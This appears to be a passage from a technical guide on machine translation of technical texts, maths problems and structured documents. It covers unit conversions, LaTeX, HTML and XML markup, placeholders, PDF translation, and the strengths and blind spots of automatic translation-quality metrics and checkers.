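| What the translator does | Translated figures | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the miles | 30 miles at 12 miles per hour | 2 h 30 min |
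| Writes "kilometres" for "miles" throughout | 30 km at 12 km/h | 2 h 30 min |
| Converts both figures and rounds | 48 km at 19 km/h | about 2 h 32 min |
| Writes "kilometres" for the distance only | 30 km at 12 miles per hour | about 1 h 33 min |

Changing the unit label throughout works because the answer depends only on the ratio of the two figures. Converting the figures properly is more faithful to the facts, but rounding has changed the answer so that it no longer matches the answer key. If the question asked for a distance instead of a time, even an exact conversion would require a new key.

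DeepL's translations in the study by Thellmann and colleagues contain several changes to units. In a Danish problem, a boy's distance from school changes from 2 miles to 3 km. If the question were how far he travels in five return trips, the answer key would still give 20, but the correct answer to the Danish version would be 30. In a Danish law question, a tract of 200 acres later becomes 200 hectares, which is about two and a half times the area.

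A maths problem translated into Romanian gives the price of nuts per kilogram instead of per pound. If the change is consistent throughout, as Thellmann and colleagues report, the prices are less realistic but the arithmetic is the same. Half a kilogram at $10 a kilogram costs $5, just as half a pound did at $10 a pound. They therefore overstate the problem when they say the change invalidates the calculation.

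Changing the unit without converting the number causes an error when the solution needs a fact from outside the problem, such as a conversion factor. For example, a tank 2 feet long, 2 feet wide and 3 feet high has a volume of about 340 litres. If the translation changes feet to metres but keeps the numbers, the answer becomes 12,000 litres. DeepL turned feet and cubic feet into metres and cubic metres in a Slovenian school problem, and a model that had solved the English version got the Slovenian one wrong.

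In a manual, changing the unit without converting the number is always wrong, because the quantities are real. A hoist with a limit of 500 pounds can carry about 227 kg, so a translation that says "500 kg" allows more than twice the safe load. Maximum values should be rounded down and minimum values rounded up. A limit of 226.8 kg should become 226 or 225 kg, because 230 kg is over the limit. In exercises, it is usually safest to keep the original units. If local readers don't know them, the translator can replace them, but then someone has to solve the problem again and check the answer key.

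## Tables, formulas, markup and punctuation

When a language model translates a table, it can copy a number correctly but put it in the wrong column. The model receives the table as lines of text, in which a few special characters separate the cells and rows. These characters are a kind of markup, the codes that also mark headings, links, formulas and bold type. The model has to copy nearly all markup exactly while it translates the words in between.

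### How a table, a formula or a tag breaks

LaTeX, the typesetting system that most mathematicians and physicists use, separates the cells of a row with `&` and ends the row with two backslashes. Here is an invented maintenance table:

```
Part   & Hours & Months \\
Filter &       & 6      \\
Belt   & 500   & 12     \\
```

The filter has no limit in hours, so its row has two ampersands with nothing between them. If the model drops one, the row becomes `Filter & 6 \\`. LaTeX still turns the file into a PDF without an error, but the 6 is now under "Hours", so a mechanic would replace the filter every six hours instead of every six months. Counting the words and numbers won't reveal the error, because they are all still there. A whole missing column, as in the Romanian olympiad problems, is easier to notice because it leaves a visible gap.

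One precaution is to make empty cells explicit. For *M3TQA* (2025), a set of questions about tables in many languages, the developers gave DeepSeek and GPT-4o each table as a list of rows, each row a list of cells. The filter row becomes `["Filter", "", "6"]`, and a program can check that it still has three entries after translation.

Zhu and colleagues, who built LaTeXTrans, describe models that drop the LaTeX command `\textbf{}`, which sets text in bold, or translate `\left` as `\左`. In a formula, `\left` makes a bracket grow to fit its contents, but `\左` normally doesn't exist, so LaTeX reports an error. Losing the bold type doesn't cause an error, but it matters in a manual that prints its warnings in bold.

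HTML, used for web pages, and XML, used for manuals and articles, put pairs of tags around pieces of text, and these tags have to move when the word order changes. In "Please `<b>`switch off`</b>` the pump", the tags make the verb bold. The usual German translation, "Bitte schalten Sie die Pumpe aus", splits the verb into "schalten" and "aus". Making only the verb bold now takes two pairs of tags, so a program that checks whether the number of tags matches the source would reject this correct translation. A translator can avoid the problem by writing "Bitte die Pumpe `<b>`ausschalten`</b>`", but this means choosing the wording to suit the markup.

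### Quotation marks and escaped characters

Some characters serve as both punctuation and code. In JSON, straight double quotation marks show where a text begins and ends. A straight quotation mark inside the text therefore needs a backslash in front of it, which programmers call escaping. This invented example shows what can happen in German:

```
English: "hint": "Press \"Start\" to begin."
Broken:  "hint": "Drücken Sie „Start", um zu beginnen."
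Correct: "hint": "Drücken Sie „Start“, um zu beginnen."
```

In the broken line, the straight quotation mark after "Start" ends the text too early. German words then appear where the next entry should be, so the program can't read the file. The correct line uses the German closing quotation mark, which has no special meaning in JSON and so needs no backslash.

*MAATS* (2025), a translation system with automatic checks based on MQM, groups missing closing quotation marks with spelling and capitalisation errors, although one missing mark can make a whole file unreadable.

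A missing backslash can also delete text. In LaTeX, a percent sign starts a comment, and LaTeX ignores the rest of the line. To print the sign, authors write `\%`. Suppose a model translates `Add at most 5\% acid and stir for ten minutes.` into German as `Höchstens 5 % Säure zugeben und zehn Minuten rühren.` The PDF will contain only "Höchstens 5" ("at most 5"), and LaTeX will give no warning.

FastAPI, a Python tool for building web services, uses language models to translate its documentation, and its developers test them on a page of difficult cases called the *LLM test file*. One sentence on the page has quotations inside quotations, and the developers expect the model to get it wrong. They correct the translation by hand and mainly want to know whether the model keeps the correction when it next translates the page. Quotation marks in code, as in `pip install "foo[bar]"`, must stay unchanged.

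In a copy of FastAPI's translation prompt in Debian's software archive, the comment `# Print greeting` becomes `# Gruß ausgeben` in German, but the command below it, `echo "Hello, World!"`, stays in English. The model must translate link text and usually leave the address unchanged, except that full links to FastAPI's own pages should lead to the translated version. Headings end with a label in curly brackets that other pages link to, so changing it would break those links. According to FastAPI's *Translations*, at least one native speaker must approve any change to a language's prompt.

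A comma separates decimals in many languages, but it can also change the meaning of a sentence. "No, water is needed" and "No water is needed" have opposite meanings, and a model given the second cannot detect a missing comma. *Assessing and Improving Punctuation Robustness in English-Marathi Machine Translation* (2026) presents a test for such errors and compares two remedies: restoring the English punctuation before translating, and translating the faulty text directly into Marathi.

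### Placeholders

Copying codes is risky, so many systems hide them from the model. *Machine Translation of Mathematical Text* (2020) describes an early version for English-to-French translation. A program replaced each formula with a token, so "Let Y have mean μ and variance σ²" became something like "Let Y have mean MATH1X and variance MATH2X". After translation, the program put the formulas back.

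Other tools mark the text to be translated instead of the codes. Microsoft's *Continuous Translations* explains how a script breaks a Markdown page into a tree of headings, paragraphs and other parts. The script labels each translatable piece with a marker such as `[T001]`, asks the model to translate the pieces, and uses the markers to find each translation in the model's output.

The model can still lose a placeholder. *From Tool Use to Technological Agency* (2026), a paper on teaching translation technology, gives the example "Delete {count} files?", where the software replaces {count} with a number. A fluent Catalan version, "Vols eliminar els fitxers seleccionats?" ("Do you want to delete the selected files?"), leaves out the number, so someone about to delete 4,000 files instead of four would get no warning. The paper suggests "Vols eliminar {count} fitxers?", which is right for most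 numbers but not for one, because "fitxers" is plural. Polish needs three forms (1 plik, 2 pliki, 5 plików), so a single sentence with a placeholder isn't enough.

Placeholders can also hide text that needs translating. Mathematicians often write words inside formulas, such as "if" and "otherwise" in a definition with two cases. If a system replaces the whole formula with a placeholder, those words stay in English.

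### LaTeXTrans step by step

LaTeXTrans combines placeholders with several language-model calls that check or support each other. It works in five steps:

1. **Parsing.** A paper may consist of many files, so the program first merges them and marks where each one began and ended.
2. **Placeholders.** It replaces captions with tokens, then does the same for formulas, tables and figures, and splits the remaining text into sections. Authors can define their own types of block, so a fixed list can't cover them all. A language model decides whether each unfamiliar block needs translation.
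3. **Translation.** The model translates one unit at a time. It also receives a summary of the preceding text and a growing list of terms with the translations used so far.
4. **Validation.** Another model call checks the result and lists errors. The faulty units go back to the translator together with this list.
5. **Reassembly.** The program puts all the pieces back, chooses a version of LaTeX that suits the document and produces the PDF.

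Zhu and colleagues tested the system on 100 English papers from the preprint server arXiv, including ten long surveys.

| Subject | Compiled in Chinese | Compiled in Japanese | Compiled in Korean | Formatting errors per paper, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science (50 papers) | 94% | 76% | 86% | 0.18 |
| Physics (30) | 100% | 93% | 90% | 0.37 |
| Mathematics (20) | 100% | 95% | 100% | 1.15 |
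| All (100) | 97% | 85% | 90% | 0.43 |

In the Chinese results, whether a paper compiled was a poor guide to whether its formatting was correct. All 20 mathematics papers compiled, yet they contained about 23 of the 43 formatting errors in the whole set. Computer science papers had the fewest errors but were the only ones that sometimes failed to compile.

Typical errors in files that compile are missing bold type, garbled passages and cross-references that lead to the wrong place. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, "[?]" appears where a citation number should be. They count a damaged command only once per document, even if it breaks dozens of references, so a reader may see many more faults than the table shows.

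Human judges compared LaTeXTrans's Chinese versions of the mathematics and computer science papers with those from a rival tool, gpt-academic. They found perfect formatting in 59 of 67 LaTeXTrans documents and 49 of 69 gpt-academic documents. The totals differ, apparently because the judges saw only files that compiled. The table below assumes this and counts all 70 papers.

| Result | LaTeXTrans | gpt-academic |
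|---|---|---|
| Perfect formatting | 59 | 49 |
| Minor errors | 4 | 13 |
| Severe errors | 4 | 7 |
| Did not compile | 3 | 1 |

LaTeXTrans clearly produced more error-free documents, but mostly because it made fewer minor errors. If we count both severe errors and files that didn't compile as failures, the two tools are almost equal, with seven and eight. Three of the four severe cases were mathematics papers, all of which had compiled.

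Hiding the codes also seems to improve the translation of the words. When GPT-4o translated the papers section by section, its average CometKiwi score was 67.2. Adding only the parser and placeholders raised it to 74.5, while the complete system scored 73.6. The validator, summary and term list therefore didn't raise the score further, although they may help in ways CometKiwi doesn't detect. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o's direct translations compiled, so we can't tell how much of the 97% is due to their system.

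### Training a model on structural rewards

Developers can train a model to handle the markup instead of hiding it. In December 2025, Song, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues from NICT, a Japanese research institute, and the software company SAP published such a method in *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with SAP's software manuals in XML.

An XML document forms a tree. A section may contain a title and two paragraphs, and one of the paragraphs may contain the name of a button. Each of these elements is a node. The team's measure, TreeSim, counts how many nodes a program would have to insert, delete or rename to turn the tree of the translation into the tree of a human reference translation. This count is the tree edit distance:

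TreeSim = 1 − (tree edit distance ÷ number of nodes in the larger tree)

If the reference has ten nodes and the translation has lost one, the distance is 1 and TreeSim is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. An exact-match test gives the same translation no credit at all. Here are some other cases with a ten-node reference:

| Translation | Edits | TreeSim | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten nodes correct | 0 | 1.00 | Yes |
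| One node missing | 1 | 0.90 | No |
| One tag renamed | 1 | 0.90 | No |
| One extra node | 1 | 0.91 | No |
| All tags correct, text still in English | 0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| XML that a program can't read | – | −0.10 | No |

The −0.10 is a fixed penalty. The English text gets full marks because TreeSim compares only the tags, so TreeSim does not measure the quality of the translation itself.

Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 real pairs of documents plus some artificial ones. They then had it produce eight translations of each document and scored each one with TreeSim. The training made translations that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. TreeSim's partial credit should help here, because if all eight translations contain small mistakes, an exact-match test scores them all zero and the training can't favour the closest one.

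The next table shows how many of the 190 test documents in each direction had exactly the right tree. The first column of results comes from prompting a model, apparently the same Llama model, with complete examples but without training it.

| Direction | Prompting | First training stage | With TreeSim rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 76.8% | 85.3% | 87.4% |
| Chinese to English | 82.1% | 83.7% | 86.8% |
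| English to Japanese | 67.4% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| Japanese to English | 80.0% | 82.1% | 87.4% |

The rewards added 3.7 points on average and hardly changed the quality of the text. Partial credit helped less than the theory might suggest, since using exact match as the reward gave an average of 86.7%, compared with 87.5% for TreeSim. Even after training, about one document in eight still had the wrong structure, though many of these were valid XML. From English into Japanese, programs could read 182 of the 190 translations, but only 168 had the right tree, so 14 would open normally with something missing or misplaced.

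Song and colleagues found that their model performed about as well as a prompted GPT-4o on most measures for English to Japanese. Across all four directions, GPT-4o was better, especially at preserving the markup. The method still makes a small model competitive with a much larger one, which is useful for a company that has to run its own system.

The team also compared 60 finished Japanese pages from the trained model with those from a prompted model, which again seems to have been Llama. There was only one annotator, who preferred the trained model's page 29 times and the prompted model's page 13 times, with 18 ties.

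### GPT-4o on journal articles

Earlier in 2025, *Science Across Languages* (Kleidermacher and Zou, 2025) had already suggested that a good prompt might be enough. Kleidermacher and Zou had GPT-4o translate scientific articles in JATS, the XML format that most journals use, into 28 languages. In 348 translations, they found only one nesting error (an element in the wrong place inside another) and no cut-off text. They put the accuracy at 99.7%.

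That is hard to compare with the roughly 87% in the SAP test, where the models had to reproduce each document in one go. Kleidermacher and Zou protected the structure before giving the text to GPT-4o. They sent about five paragraphs at a time, with the whole article as background, and translated tables and figures separately because paragraph text had sometimes ended up in a caption. They also noticed that "<" and ">" could cause GPT-4o to cut a text short, and fixed this by adding "Do not cut sentences short and include all symbols" to the prompt.

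The two studies also define success differently. Song and colleagues compared every tree with a reference and counted a single missing tag as a failure. Kleidermacher and Zou report the errors they identified but don't describe a tag-by-tag comparison, so missing italics might have gone unnoticed. Many of their 348 translations were also versions of the same articles, so the sample is less varied than 348 separate articles would be.

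Both studies nevertheless suggest that GPT-4o handles XML well, and the second shows that a careful procedure can remove most of the remaining errors. The choice of model still matters. Kleidermacher and Zou informally tried Llama 3.1 405B, about fifty times the size of the Llama model in the SAP test, and found it more prone to nesting errors than GPT-4o.

The markup doesn't seem to have made the translations less accurate. When GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions about six of the articles, it scored 95.9% using the XML translations and 96.0% using plain-text translations. However, two of the 15 researchers who read translations of their own papers complained that some terms changed from one part to another, probably because the articles were split and GPT-4o translated the parts in separate requests.

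### Keeping the tags or putting them back

The older way to translate web pages is to remove the tags, translate the plain text, and put the tags back using a program that matches target words to source words. In *CzechDocs*, Jon and Bojar (2026) compared this method with leaving the tags in the text. They tested both on 19 web pages from their collection, which comes from Czech websites for foreign residents.

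They measured BLEU twice, once with the tags included and once for the words alone.

| Method | GPT-4.1 nano, with tags | GPT-4.1 nano, words only | Aya Expanse 8B, with tags | Aya Expanse 8B, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags left in, simple prompt | 25.4 | 54.6 | 75.7 | 52.4 |
| Tags left in, told to keep them | 87.8 | 55.4 | 83.6 | 51.4 |
| Tags removed and put back | 89.0 | 50.4 | 89.6 | 49.5 |

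Telling GPT-4.1 nano to keep the HTML tags raised its score with tags from 25.4 to 87.8, so the instruction is worth including when pasting HTML into a chatbot. Adding the rest of the source page and the translations so far to the prompt then lowered the score to 79.5.

Putting the tags back with a program gave the best scores when tags were counted but the lowest scores for the words alone. The low word scores are odd because adding tags shouldn't change the words, and GPT-4.1 nano's plain-text translation scored 55.7 before the tags were put back. The program may have damaged the text or its spacing. The high scores with tags are also weak evidence of translation quality. The segments average 4.5 words and 2.1 tags, so a system that copies the tags correctly gets much of the text right without translating anything.

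Song and colleagues also tried extracting the text from SAP's manuals, translating it and putting it back into the original XML. This method preserved the overall structure but handled tags inside sentences less well than their trained model did.

Neither model in the Czech test was a leading one when the study appeared, so stronger models probably need less prompting.

### PDFs and page images

PDFs are harder to translate because they often contain no paragraphs or table cells, only instructions to draw characters at certain positions. *Structure-Preserving Document Translation via Multi-Stage LLM Pipeline* (2026), a case study on Marathi, reports that direct translation with a language model was linguistically correct but lost formatting and broke up paragraphs. Keeping the position of each piece of text throughout the process gave better results.

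*BabelDOC* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that works in a similar way. The tool records the position, font and size of everything on the page, joins paragraphs that continue in another column or on another page, and replaces formulas and citations with placeholders. To fit the translation into the original space, it starts at full size and shrinks the text in steps of 5% or 10% until the text fits or reaches a minimum size. In one example, the text ended up at 85% of full size, which would turn 10-point type into 8.5-point.

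The team tested BabelDOC on 200 pages from scientific papers, technical documentation and patents. Three bilingual annotators rated the pages from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had produced them.

| System | Layout | Accuracy | Consistent terms | Untranslated blocks per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 3.44 | 3.62 | 4.21 | 2.33 |
| PDFMathTranslate | 3.29 | 3.40 | 3.34 | 6.25 |
| BabelDOC | 4.59 | 4.28 | 4.47 | 2.85 |

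BabelDOC had the best ratings but left more text untranslated than DeepL, an average of nearly three blocks per page. Yang and colleagues suggest that the software may have failed to extract these blocks, in which case a better language model wouldn't help. A second evaluation by Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer untranslated blocks for BabelDOC (1.70) than for DeepL (2.03) and rated the two equally accurate. BabelDOC's advantage in layout is therefore better established than its advantage in accuracy.

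Scans and photographs store text as an image, so the system first has to read the page. In *ICDAR 2025 Competition on End-to-End Document Image Machine Translation Towards Complex Layouts* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), teams translated English page images into Chinese. The best system scored 70.5 BLEU when the organisers supplied the recognised words and their positions, and 60.8 when it had only the image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that separate text recognition is more reliable. However, the first task used web documents and the second used scientific papers, so the gap may be due more to the documents than to the method of text recognition.

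In the task with recognised words, training mattered far more than size. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the contest's data scored 66.2. The score was 10.6 for an entry that used a Llama model with about 400 billion parameters, without further training, to put the words in order for a small translation model.

Poor photographs make pages harder to read and translate. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DocPTBench*, tested general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on clean pages and on photographed versions with shadows, folds or distortion, most of them simulated. BLEU scores for translation were an average of 12% lower on the photographed pages. In a separate test of reading alone, PaddleOCR-VL, a specialised reading program, scored 88.0 out of 100 for table structure on clean English pages and 54.3 on photographed ones. Its score rose to 82.5 after other software had flattened the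 images, so it's worth straightening a photograph before translating it.

Newer models read pages better but still make many mistakes. *Dr. DocBench* (2026), a test with deliberately difficult documents, gives GPT-5.5 an overall score of 61.9 and GPT-4o 49.7. Their error scores for formulas, where 0 is perfect, were 0.36 and 0.47 respectively. Some apparent errors are harmless. PaddleOCR put its formulas between pairs of dollar signs while the answer key used `\[` and `\]`, and this difference alone raised its error score.

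*HiSciBench* (2025) found that models translated scientific documents less precisely from page images than from text. If the original LaTeX, HTML or Word file is available, it is therefore a better source for translation than a PDF or scan.

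## What automatic checks catch and miss

Counting segments or compiling a file can reveal a lost condition or a broken table, but finding a wrong word in an intact sentence requires a check of meaning. Five kinds of meaning check are in use, and each typically misses certain errors.

| Check | Input | Output | An error that can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric with a reference, such as COMET | Translation, human translation, often the source | A number | An error that the human translation shares, such as "every additional glass" for "every second glass" |
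| Quality estimation, such as CometKiwi | Source, translation | A number | Two Polish names for the same boot lid |
| Language model marking errors | Source, translation | A list of passages with severities | A missing "square", which leaves no wrong word to mark |
| Back-translation | Source, translation put back into the source language | A similarity score | "Blei" (the metal) for an electrical lead |
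| Solver-based check | Translated problem, answer key | Solved or not solved | "Thursday" for "Tuesday" |

### One number for a whole passage

The simplest metrics compare words. Suppose a German warning has the reference translation "Do not open the valve while the pump is running." Precision is the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that the translation contains. F1 combines the two:

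F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Translation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve while the pump is running. | 8 of 8 | 8 of 10 | 0.89 |
| Keep the valve closed as long as the pump runs. | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.40 |

The dangerous translation scores more than twice as high as the correct one. COMET was trained on human ratings, so it should handle changes in wording better, but it also returns a single number, which doesn't show where the problem is.

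In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared dozens of such programs with human ratings. The system column below shows how well a program ranks whole translation systems. The passage column shows how often it agrees with a human annotator on which of two translations of the same passage is better, or that they are equally good. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and cover the 14 language pairs with reference translations.

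| Program | What it sees | Systems | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source, translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1 | Translation, reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Translation, reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | Source, translation, reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Control program | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | Source, translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Control program | Source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

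GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking translation systems, but on single passages it did no better than a control program that has no access to the source text. CometKiwi did worse than this control on both tasks. Without the source, a program can assess how well a translation reads but not whether it is faithful, so a good CometKiwi score for one page of a manual is weak evidence that the page is translated correctly.

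The texts were general, long and deliberately difficult, and Lavie and colleagues were surprised that simple metrics did so well. Some of the translation systems had also been tuned to raise their COMET scores. Without those systems, COMET-22's figure for ranking systems rises to 0.770. Translations chosen using COMET therefore need to be evaluated by another method.

Metrics that compare wording also depend on a good reference translation. Their agreement with humans was about 0.15 lower in language pairs where annotators rated the human translations poorly.

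In one test designed to find weaknesses, CometKiwi and similar programs often gave high scores to translations that began faithfully and then drifted into fluent but irrelevant text. In another, some programs gave unexpected scores when the source or the translation was empty, so it is safer to check for empty segments before scoring.

Automatic checks can miss even gross failures. Some systems wrote Serbian in Latin letters although the task required Cyrillic. When Lavie and colleagues tested how well checking programs could identify the worst Serbian translations, a second human annotator reached an F1 of 86% and the best program 74%. They chose each program's cut-off score after seeing which worked best, so the programs would probably do worse in practice. A few lines of code can check the alphabet more reliably than these programs.

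For 2026, WMT added the task of judging whether a segment is free of errors, which is closer to what a publisher wants to know. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe an entry in which GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off, scores up to 20 segments at a time. Every segment above a certain score counts as error-free.

Setting that cut-off score is difficult because the best value for one set of human ratings may be wrong for the next, and WMT changed its rating method in 2026. Garland and Berger therefore looked for a set-up whose results change little when the cut-off is slightly off, even if another set-up performs better at its best cut-off. Their paper predates the official results. The proceedings of the *Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation* (2026) describe a related method that combines the verdicts of several language models to predict whether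 a translation has any major or critical errors.

### Marking the errors

A list of errors is more useful to a reviser than a score. In the 2025 contest, programs had to mark the passages that contained errors and rate each error as minor or major. Lavie and colleagues scored the programs using F1, calculated from characters. Precision was the share of characters marked by the program that the annotator had also marked, and recall was the share of characters marked by the annotator that the program had also marked. A mark with the wrong severity earned half credit.

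The best program by this measure was GemSpanEval, a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B trained on earlier error annotations. It had an average F1 of 13.5%, compared with 47.5% for a second human annotator. Its recall was 10.9%, so it missed about 89% of what the annotators had marked. If such a program finds no errors, that is only weak evidence that the translation has none.

The human average is less impressive than it looks, as some of the individual language pairs show.

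| Language pair | GemSpanEval, F1 | Second annotator, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English to Maasai | 35.4% | 93.4% |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 20.6% | 78.0% |
| English to Icelandic | 22.3% | 38.2% |
| Czech to German | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| English to Czech | 10.1% | 18.2% |
| English to Japanese | 5.9% | 12.0% |

In Maasai and Arabic, annotators often marked whole passages as wrong, which makes agreement easy. In Japanese, two people hardly ever marked the same characters. Across the 14 language pairs with a second annotator, median agreement is about 34% for people and 10% for GemSpanEval. That is still a wide gap, but because people agree so little with each other, no program could score close to 100% on this test.

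Omissions are hard to mark with this method because the missing words aren't in the translation. WMT (2026) gave omissions a separate field, where a program can enter "minor" or "major" but can't record what is missing or where. The scoring rules deduct 10 points for a major error, so a translation that reverses the meaning of one safety warning can still score 90 out of 100.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* describes a method that checks for three kinds of error separately. GPT-4.1 mini compares each segment with its source to find errors of meaning, then checks the translation alone for errors of language. Finally, it checks the whole translated document for inconsistent names and terms. In one Czech text about a workshop that made files (the tools), the model flagged that the German translation had turned the file-making tradition into a "tradition of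 the pilgrims".

The third step should catch two names for the same car part. It changed the scores of 10.1% of the items, but changed whether a segment was judged error-free in only 0.7%. The model had trouble keeping track of terms in long documents and flagged ordinary grammatical endings as inconsistencies. The developers discarded the mildest of these flags. Because this step checks only consistency, a term that is wrong in the same way throughout would pass, and only the comparison with the source could reveal it.

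### Test questions translated by DeepL

Thellmann and colleagues tested error marking on material closer to technical text. They took exam questions, school mathematics and other test items that DeepL had translated from English. Professional translators or linguists marked the errors in 225 of these items, 25 in each of nine languages. Four language models and xCOMET-XXL, a program trained to mark translation errors, then checked the same items.

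| Checker | Recall | F1 | F1 by characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The first two columns count whole errors. If the professionals marked 100 errors, GPT-5.2 would find 44 and mark about 16 other passages. xCOMET-XXL would find 32 and mark nearly 100 others. These conversions are rough because the published figures are averages over nine languages. They suggest that GPT-5.2's marks are usually worth checking, but a reviser who reads only the marked passages would miss more than half of the errors.

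Only one person annotated each language, so we don't know how well a second professional would have agreed. With only 25 items per language, the results also vary a lot, and GPT-5.2's F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78. Some disagreements came from the English source text. One question had "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and DeepL translated "plants" faithfully into German, which a checker might still call a translation error.

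Scores also depend on how closely the marks must match. Two marks counted as the same error only if their overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter one. If a person marks "the red lead" and a model marks "red lead to the", they share only eight of the shorter mark's 12 characters, so the model gets no credit. In a separate test with planted errors, allowing up to three extra tokens on either side raised Mistral-Large's F1 for errors of meaning from 0.34 to 0.60.

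Boundaries alone can't explain GPT-5.2's disagreements with the professionals, because its score is lower on the character-based measure, which gives credit for partial overlap. The team inspected some items by hand and found that GPT-5.2 sometimes missed subtle differences in meaning and objected to acceptable human corrections.

The team also examined whether translation errors affect test results, using 4,993 answers that eight language models had given to 651 translated items. This time the automatic checkers marked the errors. The team controlled for the language, the test, the model, whether the model had answered the English version correctly, and whether GPT-5.2 had found a fault in that version.

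Models were 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points less likely to answer a question correctly when its translation had at least one error, depending on which language model had marked the errors. Among questions that the answering model had got right in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. GPT-5.2 found at least one error in 63% of the translated cases, and that error rate would lower the average score by about 4.3 points (0.63 × 6.76). The ranking of the models hardly changed.

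These are correlations. Long questions offer more chances for a translation error and may also be harder to answer in a foreign language, which would exaggerate the effect. But the checkers miss many errors, so some of the translations they mark as clean are faulty, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

### Solving the translated problem

In a solver-based check, a model solves the translated problem, and a program compares its answer with the answer key or with the model's answer to the original. This check can find errors that change the answer, as it did for Peter's team in MGSM.

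The check can't find errors that the solver works around, such as the "Thursday" in MGSM that should have been "Tuesday". Here is a similar problem, invented for the purpose:

> Anna bakes 12 rolls on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. How many rolls does she bake on Thursday?

The correct response is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model will probably answer 24, because school problems nearly always have an answer and 24 is the only plausible one. It may also have seen the original in its training data, since MGSM has been public for years. A pupil who takes the text literally can't use either of these to find the intended answer.

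Other errors, such as confusing "subarray" with "subsequence" when all the numbers are positive, don't change the answer for a particular input. For programming problems, it is therefore important to run the solver's program on the full hidden test data, not just the printed sample.

The drop in accuracy that Thellmann and colleagues measured suggests how much a single solver would miss. Suppose a model has solved 1,000 problems in English, and 100 of the translations contain an error. The failure rates below are invented, but the nine-point difference between them matches the estimate for errors marked by GPT-5.2.

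| Translations | Number | Solver fails | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without errors | 900 | 5% | 45 | 855 |
| With errors | 100 | 14% | 14 | 86 |

The check would flag 59 translations, 45 of them fine, and miss 86 faulty ones. It should do better with serious errors, because the estimate also includes minor ones that are unlikely to change an answer. Asking the solver to report any missing or contradictory information before it calculates might catch cases like Anna's rolls.

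A translated maintenance manual can't be checked by calculating an answer. Someone could write questions about it instead, as Kleidermacher and Zou did for journal articles, but these would test only the details they cover.

### Translating back

Back-translation is popular with people who can't read the target language. A similarity score can miss a dropped word, as with the Arabic programming tasks. A person who closely compares the back-translation with the original would probably notice that "square" is missing, but some errors disappear when the text is translated back.

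| German translation of "Connect the red lead" | Possible back-translation | Is the German right? |
|---|---|---|
| Verbinden Sie das rote Blei | Connect the red lead | No, "Blei" is the metal |
| Verbinden Sie die rote Leitung | Connect the red wire | Yes |

If "lead", meaning a cable, is mistranslated as the metal, translating it back into English gives "lead" again, so the error doesn't show. The correct translation comes back as a different word, such as "cable", and looks suspicious. A language model may also repair an odd sentence while translating it back, which can hide an error.

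Back-translation is better at showing when a translation has merged two terms into one. For example, an error is obvious if "high precision but low accuracy" comes back as "high accuracy but low accuracy".

### Letting a model make the corrections

A model that can mark errors can also try to correct them. The 2025 contest tested this on 6,000 translations from English into six languages, most of them produced by language models. According to Lavie and colleagues, four of the six entries lowered the average CometKiwi score. The best entry had a selected model retranslate the segment, which raised the average by 0.020 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1.

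CometKiwi is unreliable on single passages, so a small drop in its score doesn't prove that an entry made the translation worse. But the entry told to correct only errors also scored 0.118 lower on BLEURT, another learned metric, which compares translations with human references. Icelandic, where the original translations were weaker, improved most often. When a translation is already good, a correcting model has few errors to fix and can easily make the text worse.

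*Diagnose, Then Repair* (Wang and Wu, September 2026) presents a method that tries to limit the damage. They tested it on shopping texts at Amazon, with 5,000 segments in each of six languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated the texts. Claude Opus 4.5 then listed the errors, with a severity and a suggested correction for each, and another model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to correct only those errors. The table shows COMET scores out of 100.

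| Procedure | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.4 | 87.8 |
| Two stages, basic instructions | 86.5 | 88.0 |
| With error definitions and editing rules | 86.6 | 88.9 |
| With similar in-house translations as well | 89.9 | 90.8 |
| All of these aids, but one model finds and corrects the errors | 89.4 | 88.7 |

In German, nearly all of the gain came from showing the checking model similar sentences from Amazon's own collection of translations. The references for the COMET score came from the same collection, so the score may partly reward Amazon's preferred wording. CometKiwi, which uses no reference, also rose in German but fell by 1.7 points in Italian and 1.0 in Japanese. The method looks promising for companies with a large stock of checked translations.

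The evidence is mixed on whether separating the work into two stages explains Wang and Wu's results, as they claim. The two-stage method scored higher in German, Spanish and Chinese. Wang and Wu call French the exception, but their full results show that one model doing both jobs scored slightly higher in Italian and Japanese as well. The two versions also used different models to make the corrections, with Opus 4.5 making them in the one-stage version.

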